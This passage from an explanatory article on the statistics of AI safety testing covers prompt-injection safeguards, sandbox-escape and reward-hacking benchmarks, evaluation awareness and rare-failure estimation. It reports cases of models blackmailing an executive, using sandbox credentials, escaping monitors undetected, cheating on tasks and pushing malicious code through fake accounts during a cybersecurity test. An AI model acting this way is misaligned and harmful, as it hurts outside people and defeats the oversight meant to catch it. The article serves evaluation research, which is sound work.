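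| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards | Reduction with improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 86% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 83% |

This design separates the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards lowered the rate of successful attacks by 42%, while adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 86%. The original safeguards removed about 22% of successful attacks on the two Sonnet models but only 5% on Opus 4.5, a drop of 0.4 percentage points that could easily be chance. A developer who had tested them only on Sonnet would have overestimated their effect on Opus. The improved safeguards worked about equally well on all four models, which makes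 it more plausible that they would also work on a fifth.

In the later test, the improved safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%. These rates can't be fairly compared with the 11.2% measured in August because the two tests used different attacks and different counts.

A rate of 1.4% in 2,200 attempts, the smallest sample in Anthropic's range, has an interval of about 1% to 2% if the attempts are independent. But if outcomes within the same environment have a correlation of 0.3, the attempts carry about as much information as 72 independent ones, and the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The rate dropped consistently across four models, so the reduction is much more credible than the exact figure.

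The rate per attempt also doesn't show how many of the 22 environments the attacker succeeded in. A rate of 1.4% means about 31 successes in 2,200 attempts. All 31 might have come in one environment, which would leave the developer one weak spot to fix. They might instead have been spread across all 22, in which case a persistent attacker would nearly always get through eventually. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of environments with at least one success. It acknowledges that a rate of 1% still represents meaningful risk.

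### Comparing models is a different experiment

In a trial of a mechanism, the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the agent and the tasks the same, so a large difference between the arms must come from that change. Comparing two models can help a customer choose one, but the models differ in their training data, size, training methods and much else, so the comparison does not show which of those differences made one model safer.

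One test from the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

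Anthropic described its sandbox evaluation two weeks later. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, explain that it gives a model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. According to the Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and it distinguishes three outcomes:

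- The model tries to reach something outside the sandbox. The newest models did this in 21% to 32% of scenarios.
- The model uses what it finds there.
- The model uses it without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned. The newest models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%.

The 3.1% and 39% figures are probably rates of the middle outcome, since they describe use and are both higher than the rates of misaligned use. A company could truthfully say that its newest model fails in about 1%, 3% or 25% of scenarios, depending on which outcome it calls a failure.

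If the launch figures also come from about 1,700 scenarios, 3.1% and 3.3% are about 53 and 56 scenarios, a difference much too small to rank the two models. The gap between 3.1% and 39% would be statistically significant even if each of the 26 sandboxes counted as a single trial. The rates would then be about 1 failure in 26 against 10 in 26, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.005.

Still, nobody can credit that gap to a particular mechanism. Anthropic's researchers think training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped, but 杨 reports that they have not fully established why the newer models do better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) adds that Anthropic's launch report barely estimates how much Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests changes its behaviour.

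Siren also contains real trials of safety mechanisms, in which Anthropic kept the model the same and added protection. Models tried to reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when they were given instructions describing the sandbox, its limits and what to do when access is denied. Anthropic then combined those instructions with a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and with its auto mode, which checks the agent's actions. Misaligned use fell to 0% in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

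Mythos 5, the least safe of the models, provides the best evidence here. Its misaligned use fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, or from about 440 scenarios to one or two if Anthropic used all 1,700. The newest models had only about 10 to 27 failures for the mechanisms to prevent. Testing on an older model therefore takes fewer runs, as does picking scenarios with a high failure rate, but the developer has to justify assuming that the mechanism works equally well on newer models.

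The 0% results are harder to turn into an upper bound because the bound depends on what counts as one trial. It would be 0.18% if the 1,700 scenarios were independent, but about 11% if each sandbox counted as a single trial. The 11% figure is the safer one to use for a sandbox with a flaw that Anthropic did not think of.

### Rankings of models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, compares models from many companies. Gray Swan runs the tests itself and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists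 other results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Calculating an interval for these percentages requires the number of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and a single cheat would give a rate of 0.8%. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which no whole number of cheats in 125 runs can produce, so some scenarios must have more than one variant and the total must be higher than 125.

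There are only 25 scenarios, so each one contributes up to 4 percentage points to the average, no matter how many times it is run. A single scenario in which Fable 5.2 nearly always cheats and Astra never does could explain the whole difference between 4.1% and 0.8%. A new set of 25 scenarios could easily reverse their order, but it would be very unlikely to reverse the order of Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because a gap of 62 points requires a difference in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

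Gray Swan does publish counts for its public contests, in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be less than 0.03 percentage points wide. But the attempts came from only 4,508 people, of whom 1,179 (26%, give or take about 1.3 points) succeeded at least once.

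Grader errors also affect these comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the rates as lower-bound estimates, because the grader may miss some cases. If a grader misses the same share of failures in both arms of a trial, the measured relative reduction is still correct, but the absolute reduction is too small. False alarms add roughly the same amount to the measured failure rate in both arms, which leaves the absolute reduction nearly unchanged but makes the relative reduction look smaller than it is.

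Test builders can avoid much of this by designing failures that a program can recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes an existing benchmark of programming tasks and adds detectable opportunities to cheat. It also tests whether a warning prompt prevents cheating that the prompt does not describe. This is useful to test for any mechanism, since developers can only warn about failures they have thought of. However, a program will detect cheating that uses the planted opportunities more reliably than other cheating.

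### Finding causes inside a simulation

Simulated trials are good at showing what causes a behaviour under test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 20,111 agents in 17 experiments to study whether cheating spreads between agents that share their work. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Some experiments changed only whether a teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected, which isolates the effect of the label more cleanly than a study of agents in ordinary use could.

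Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In another experiment, agents started a new problem with an empty shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. If each group had only 100 independent agents, the 95% confidence interval for this 38-point difference would be about 25 to 51 points. The experiments averaged nearly 1,200 agents each.

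In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents influence one another, so each network is closer to a single trial than to 256. The experiments that changed the label give clearer evidence of cause, because Vaid controlled which label each agent saw.

The result matters for the approval check because the check works by rejecting bad actions. If the payment company's agents share a log of past attempts, a blocked payment might remain there as an example for other agents to copy. The company's trial would not reveal this because it runs one agent at a time. To test for this, the engineers would have to run groups of agents with a shared log and vary whether blocked payments stay in it.

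## From simulated results to claims about deployment

A simulated trial measures how often an agent fails in situations that its designers wrote. Customers want to know how often it will fail in use, which also depends on how often each kind of situation comes up:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of situation of (share of real runs × failure rate in that situation)

Simulations can estimate how often an agent fails in each kind of situation, but the designers choose how often each situation appears. If they fill the test with situations meant to make the agent fail, as they should when they want enough failures to study, the average failure rate will be much higher than in use. If they leave out a situation that the agent handles badly, the average may be much lower. People can therefore conclude too much from a simulated study, either by quoting a high failure rate from a contrived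 scenario as the real-world rate or by quoting a large reduction as proof that an agent is now safe.

### Blackmail in 96 of 100 runs

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether language models would act against the companies that deploy them. Each of 16 models played "Alex", an agent that reads all of a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex's instructions are to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is moving to a global outlook and that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex later that day with a system that has the opposite goals. They also show that Kyle is having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him, although nobody tells it to.

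Anthropic ran each model 100 times and then removed the goal conflict, or both the conflict and the threat of replacement. The table shows how many runs out of 100 ended in blackmail for five of the models.

| Model | Goal conflict and threat | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
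| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result of 96 out of 100 is a fairly precise measurement of this one scenario, with a 95% interval of about 90% to 99%. But all 100 runs used the same prompt, so for a claim about office agents in general, the sample size is one scenario. The table shows that blackmail rates can change a lot with the scenario. GPT-4.1's rate is 80% or 0% depending on whether its goals conflict with the company's, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0% to 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

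The scenario was also not a random sample, because Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors shared his views, which left blackmail as the only way to succeed. They acknowledge this and add that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. They also note that the prompt put the important facts side by side, which may have led the models to use the affair just because it was there. They knew of no such case in real use and did not expect the scenarios to be common.

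The rate of blackmail from this scenario in deployment would be the 96% multiplied by the share of real sessions in which an agent faces this situation. If that share were one in a million, the scenario would add about one case of blackmail per million sessions. Nobody has measured the share, so the study gives no estimate of how often agents blackmail people in deployment.

The absence of blackmail in the control condition is good evidence that the threat and the goal conflict caused the blackmail, but weak evidence that a model never blackmails anyone unprovoked. Zero cases in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, even on that prompt.

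In the same study, Anthropic tested a simple safety mechanism by adding rules to Claude Opus 4's instructions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. Blackmail fell from 96 runs to 37, a relative reduction of 61%, which is too large to be explained by the exaggeration typical of small studies. But in a second scenario, where the model could leak confidential documents to a rival company, the same rules reduced leaks only from 96 to 75, or by 22%. A developer who had tried the rules only on blackmail would have expected almost three times the effect on leaks. Neither result shows how the rules would affect an agent handling ordinary email.

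### How caveats get lost

Researchers' caveats often disappear when other people repeat a result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives an example. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretending to the worker that it was blind. The New York Times later retold the story in an article titled "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check what other hints the model received.

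Reports of a success rate sometimes omit which runs it counts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, of whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor. The article's summary gives Claude Mythos 5.2's success rate as 45% of the attempts it carried out, against 15% for earlier models. The 45% comes from the weakest sandbox and a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. These details appear only in the body of the article. If the model refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would have escaped almost as often. The 45% is the right figure for judging the monitor, but the 16% is a better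 measure of how often the model escapes.

### What links a test to real use

The test distribution is the mix of situations in the test, and the deployment distribution is the mix the agent encounters in use. Kaur argues that a test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the test distribution, and that applying this bound to the deployment distribution requires an assumption about how the two are related.

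With a definite assumption, the payment company can calculate what its 500 clean runs are worth, and two simple ones give very different answers.

Suppose first that no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate can then be at most ten times as high in use, so the upper bound rises from 0.6% to 6%. The company would need about 5,000 clean runs to bring the bound back down to 0.6%.

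Now suppose that the test matches real use except that it leaves out a share ε of real runs entirely. In the worst case, the agent fails in all of those, and the bound becomes:

(1 − ε) × bound from the test + ε

If ε is 1%, the bound after 500 clean runs is 1.6%, and no number of clean runs can bring it below 1%. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 without assuming anything about the missing situations, the company must show that its scenarios leave out fewer than 1 in 1,000 real payments. More simulation cannot show that, so the engineers would have to compare their scenarios with records of the invoices that customers actually receive.

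Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity by shared words and by a neural network's representation of meaning, with similar results. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method. Between benchmark prompts and user queries, it was about a third as much, at 0.057 or 0.055.

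This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. Their builders were instead trying to imitate people who misuse a model, and Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could be close to real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of none, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Part of the gap is probably also due to the variety of ordinary queries. Users ask about everything from recipes to code, so two user queries may also have little in common. On two other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Kaur concludes that passing both benchmarks is weak evidence about deployment, but the result also makes the distance to user queries seem less remarkable.

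Situations with similar text can also differ in ways that affect safety. An invoice with a fraudster's bank details may differ from the genuine one by only a few digits, so a similarity score would rate a test on genuine invoices as an excellent match for deployment where some are fraudulent. The engineers need to compare situations by what could make the agent fail. Even then, a clean result against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how often attackers who can adapt will succeed.

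### Models that recognise a test

Both calculations for the payment company assumed that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in the same situation outside one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make that assumption false. It is also an alternative explanation for any improvement between two versions of a model, since the newer version might fail less often only because it recognizes more tests.

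Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in the anti-scheming trial, but Apollo Research also found that the models mentioned being evaluated more often after the training. The share of runs with such a mention rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. To test whether these thoughts affect behaviour, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning, removing remarks like "This might be an alignment test" from some runs and inserting them into others. Reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less likely. Because the researchers chose which runs contained the remarks, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

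Stated awareness of being evaluated still cannot explain the whole improvement. After training, o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of runs and mentioned being evaluated in 4.5%. If every mention had prevented a covert action, o3's covert action rate would otherwise have been at most 4.9%, compared with 13.0% before training. For o4-mini, the same worst case gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7%. If the two sets of figures cover the same evaluations, stated awareness accounts for at most about a third of o3's improvement and two thirds of o4-mini's.

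Awareness of testing that a model does not write down could account for more, and newer models need to write down less. 凤凰网科技 reports that in UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore weaker evidence than it was for o3.

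Stated awareness has also become much more common. In an experimental OpenAI training run without safety training, it rose from 2.0% of samples to 20.6%, so developers can expect it to grow as a side effect of making models more capable. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the tests differ from Apollo Research's, so the two sets of percentages do not form a trend. But at 96%, evaluators can no longer exclude the runs in which the model considers this possibility, because only about 20 of 500 runs would be left. Even if none of those 20 showed a failure, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

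Anthropic's blackmail study suggests how much a model's behavior can depend on whether it thinks it is being evaluated. Anthropic added an instruction asking Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. It said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. The model sorted the runs itself, so the ones it called real may have differed in other ways. The difference in blackmail rates therefore does not establish Anthropic's inference that artificial scenarios may understate how often models would misbehave in realistic ones.

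Comparing the runs with and without the notice avoids this problem. Opus 4 blackmailed in at least 86% of runs without the notice, but the overall rate with it was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs where the model gave no verdict. The notice removed most of the blackmail even though it didn't forbid blackmail. A safety prompt that merely made a scenario look more like a test could seem just as effective, and its benefit might disappear in real use.

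An approval check that runs outside the agent is less exposed to this problem than safety training, because it can block a payment whether or not the agent believes it is being tested. The payment company could still misjudge the risk. If its agent recognises the fake bank and behaves unusually well, the failure rate measured without the check will be lower than in real use, and the check will face fewer dangerous payments in the test than it would in use.

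### Replaying a real attack

A model can also misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing is real. If so, a high failure rate in simulation would overstate the danger. UK AISI was able to examine this after one of its own tests went wrong.

In July 2026 the UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

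Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if it had seen stronger evidence that the maintainer or the internet was real. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet, running it 25 times at each of nine levels of added evidence.

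After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but its attack rate stayed the same. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, which puts the true rate for this situation above about 89%. An explicit section telling it not to attack lowered the count to 3 of 25 (95% interval about 3% to 31%). For this model, a prohibition worked much better than information about who would suffer, but not well enough to rely on.

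All these runs replay one moment of one incident, so the percentages do not extend to other tasks. The replays were also simulations, and the researchers acknowledge that models sometimes notice this, which is why they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main results. Still, the experiment undermines a common excuse for bad test results, that a model which says its target is simulated would have spared a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this in real use too, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

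The replays also show that asking a model about the rules is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that continuing would harm real people. The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

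The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Opus 5.5 did so in none of its 300 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute this drop to better alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned one far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the drop.

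Other results from the same scenarios need just as much care:

- GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver malicious code. Its written reasons were mostly practical obstacles, though, so it might do so where an attack is easier.
- Opus 4.8 tried in 8% of runs. In 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the test was over, so the true rate could be higher.
- GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet.

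GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of 0%, but the transcripts suggest that a developer should worry about different things in each.

### What a contrived test can prove

Summerfield and colleagues object more broadly to research on scheming, which they compare to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took such moments as evidence of grammar without checking how often they would occur by chance. The work collapsed after one of the researchers, Herb Terrace, recorded every interaction with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

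They argue that research on scheming repeats four of the old mistakes: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of beliefs and intentions that the results do not support. They think much of the alarm comes from the cover story. An experiment in which a model wavers between finishing a task "at all costs" and obeying an order to shut down sounds menacing, but it has the same structure as a harmless-sounding one in which a model wavers between recommending two desserts after conflicting instructions. They say the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so it is little guide to how often models would resort to blackmail in less contrived settings.

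Some of these criticisms apply poorly to the blackmail study. Anthropic reported counts for 16 models and included a control condition. Conflicting instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86 of 100 runs when it had no assigned goal, and in 37 of 100 when it was instructed not to. The criticism about real-world frequency is correct, and Anthropic concedes it in its caveats.

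Defenders of contrived tests reply that the tests are meant to find out what a model can do, and that one clear case proves a behaviour is possible. Anthropic says the purpose of its study is to give early warning. Summerfield and colleagues accept that single cases can highlight a risk, but insist on replication. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Nobody can tell whether it was cheating or a mistake until it happens again. The blackmail study does replicate its result within its own scenario. The July 2026 incident then supported the general warning, since a model took harmful action against a real stranger to finish a task. The incident did not involve blackmail, and the 2025 rates could not have been used to predict how often it would happen.

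Researchers also disagree about standards of proof. Some would accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome should not change how we assess the evidence for it. Kaur's release rule addresses both concerns, because the stakes determine how low the odds of danger must be before release but do not change the likelihood ratio. A regulator can therefore judge the evidence for a danger to be weak and still delay a product because of that danger.

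A reproducible failure in a contrived scenario is useful to the payment company even if nobody knows how common the scenario is. If the agent pays an invoice with altered bank details in the simulation, the engineers know it can make this mistake and they can start fixing it. They need to know how often such invoices arrive only if they want to tell customers how much money is at risk.

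## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

The payment company may need to know whether its agent fails once in 10,000 payments or once in a million. Showing by direct sampling that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and measuring a rate of that size to within 20% takes almost ten million runs. Researchers have tried two ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs. One is to alter the agent so that it fails often, then correct for the alteration. The other is to measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rare.

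### Making failures common and correcting for it

Statisticians call the first approach importance sampling. The testers run an altered copy of the agent that fails more often than the real one. They give each failed run a weight, which is the probability that the real agent would produce exactly that run, divided by the probability that the altered copy would. The estimate is then:

failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs / number of runs

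Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) they write. Anyone who can read those probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole run. The fake bank's replies don't affect the weight, because the bank behaves the same way with both versions.

Suppose the real agent skips checking a supplier's bank details in 1 of 10,000 runs, and the altered copy does so in 1 of 5. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 runs, the copy fails about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million runs to be as precise.

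Suppose the real agent also pays an invoice twice in 3 of 10,000 runs, but the altered copy does this only once in 100,000. Then there is a 99.5% chance that the 500 runs contain no double payment, and the engineers estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 4 in 10,000. In the remaining cases, one double payment with a weight of 30 raises the estimate to about 6%. The estimates are correct on average across many tests, but a team that runs the test once will almost certainly report about a quarter of the true rate. Its data will also look reliable, because they will include about 100 failures of equal weight.

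Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They also point out that small differences between the two versions accumulate over a long run, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of that ratio varies independently by about 0.02 from token to token, 1,000 runs of 100 tokens have an effective sample size of about 960. The effective sample size falls to about 18 if each run has 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent.

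### From single tokens to whole answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a very simple version of the problem by estimating how often small language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next token when given random text. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight kinds of text. They chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls.

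Importance sampling was the most accurate method. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the token. It was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that produced them, while the leading activation method tended to overestimate. They argue that the method that overestimates may be preferable for a cautious safety audit, since an underestimate can hide a real danger.

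Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made the altered copy by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They kept the copy close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities, or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. On StrongREJECT's harmful requests and on tests of flattery and made-up facts, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

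The direct counts used only 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, and the paper lists some as low as 5 in a trillion. Yang and colleagues tested rarer events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to 1 in a billion. They make the altered copy by adjusting the model's weights. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from GPT-2 were enough to keep 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues also tried this approach, but they found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 with it.

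Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate for one request may be a poor guide to the rate for the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Similarly, a payment company that estimated its agent's failure rate on one invoice could not assume the same rate for another supplier's invoice.

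### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Anthropic's forecasting method addresses this variation between queries. For each query in a small test, the researchers estimate the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour. They then forecast the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. The researchers convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the score of the worst query rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

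This means that when p is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 1 in 2,400.

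Anthropic tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close, and the average error was about fiftyfold. The remaining forecasts must therefore have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

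The method did better at forecasting how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Its average error on this task was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers note that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

Most of the chemical and biological forecasts were for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword in it. Calculating this takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance sampling estimates for whole answers. They could predict the worst-case risk in 70% of their 7,725 reworded requests fairly reliably from the other 30%.

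Both studies drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. The payment company could make a similar forecast from a random sample of its customers' invoices, but the forecast would not cover types of fraud that appeared later. Anthropic's forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, far less than the usual gap between testing and real use.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

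*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) both alters the model and extrapolates. ALE measures how much safety fine-tuning has reduced the rate of a failure, and uses the fine-tuning to make the failure common again.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, after fine-tuning it to write more secure code. In the main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret passwords. The secure answer uses a function whose running time is designed to reveal nothing about the passwords. The failure is using an ordinary equality test, which can leak information to an attacker who times it. A program checks for the failure, so grader error is not much of a concern.

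To amplify the failure, the researchers reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each token:

log p(α) = log p(base) + α × [log p(base) − log p(fine-tuned)] + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values go beyond the base model, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning. Suppose the insecure option has odds of 1 to 100 in the base model and 1 to 10,000 in the fine-tuned one. Each increase of 1 in α then multiplies the odds by 100, so the odds are even at α = 1.

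Next, the researchers choose a value of α for the measurement. Failures should be common at that value, but if α is too high, nearly every run fails and the curve flattens, which makes extrapolation unreliable. They sample 128 ungraded answers at each of a range of values and calculate how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. They use this to build a rough proxy for the failure rate, then choose the last value before the curve flattens. In the password example, this is α = 4.5.

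They then grade 1,024 new answers at that value. In one such batch, 124 answers (12%) were failures. To extrapolate, they also need the slope, which is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. ALE gets the slope from the same batch, whereas an earlier method measured the rate at several values of α and fit a line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all possible failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of those answers' log probabilities, weighted by how often the answers occur. The researchers calculate the slope for each sampled failure from the model's token probabilities, then average the slopes.

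The last step is to follow the line back to the model of interest:

estimated rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance in α)

If the slope were 1.6, for example, a 12% rate at α = 4.5 would give estimates of about 1 in 11,000 for the base model and 1 in 55,000 for the fine-tuned one. A 10% error in the slope would change the fine-tuned model's estimate by a factor of 2.4.

### How accurate ALE is

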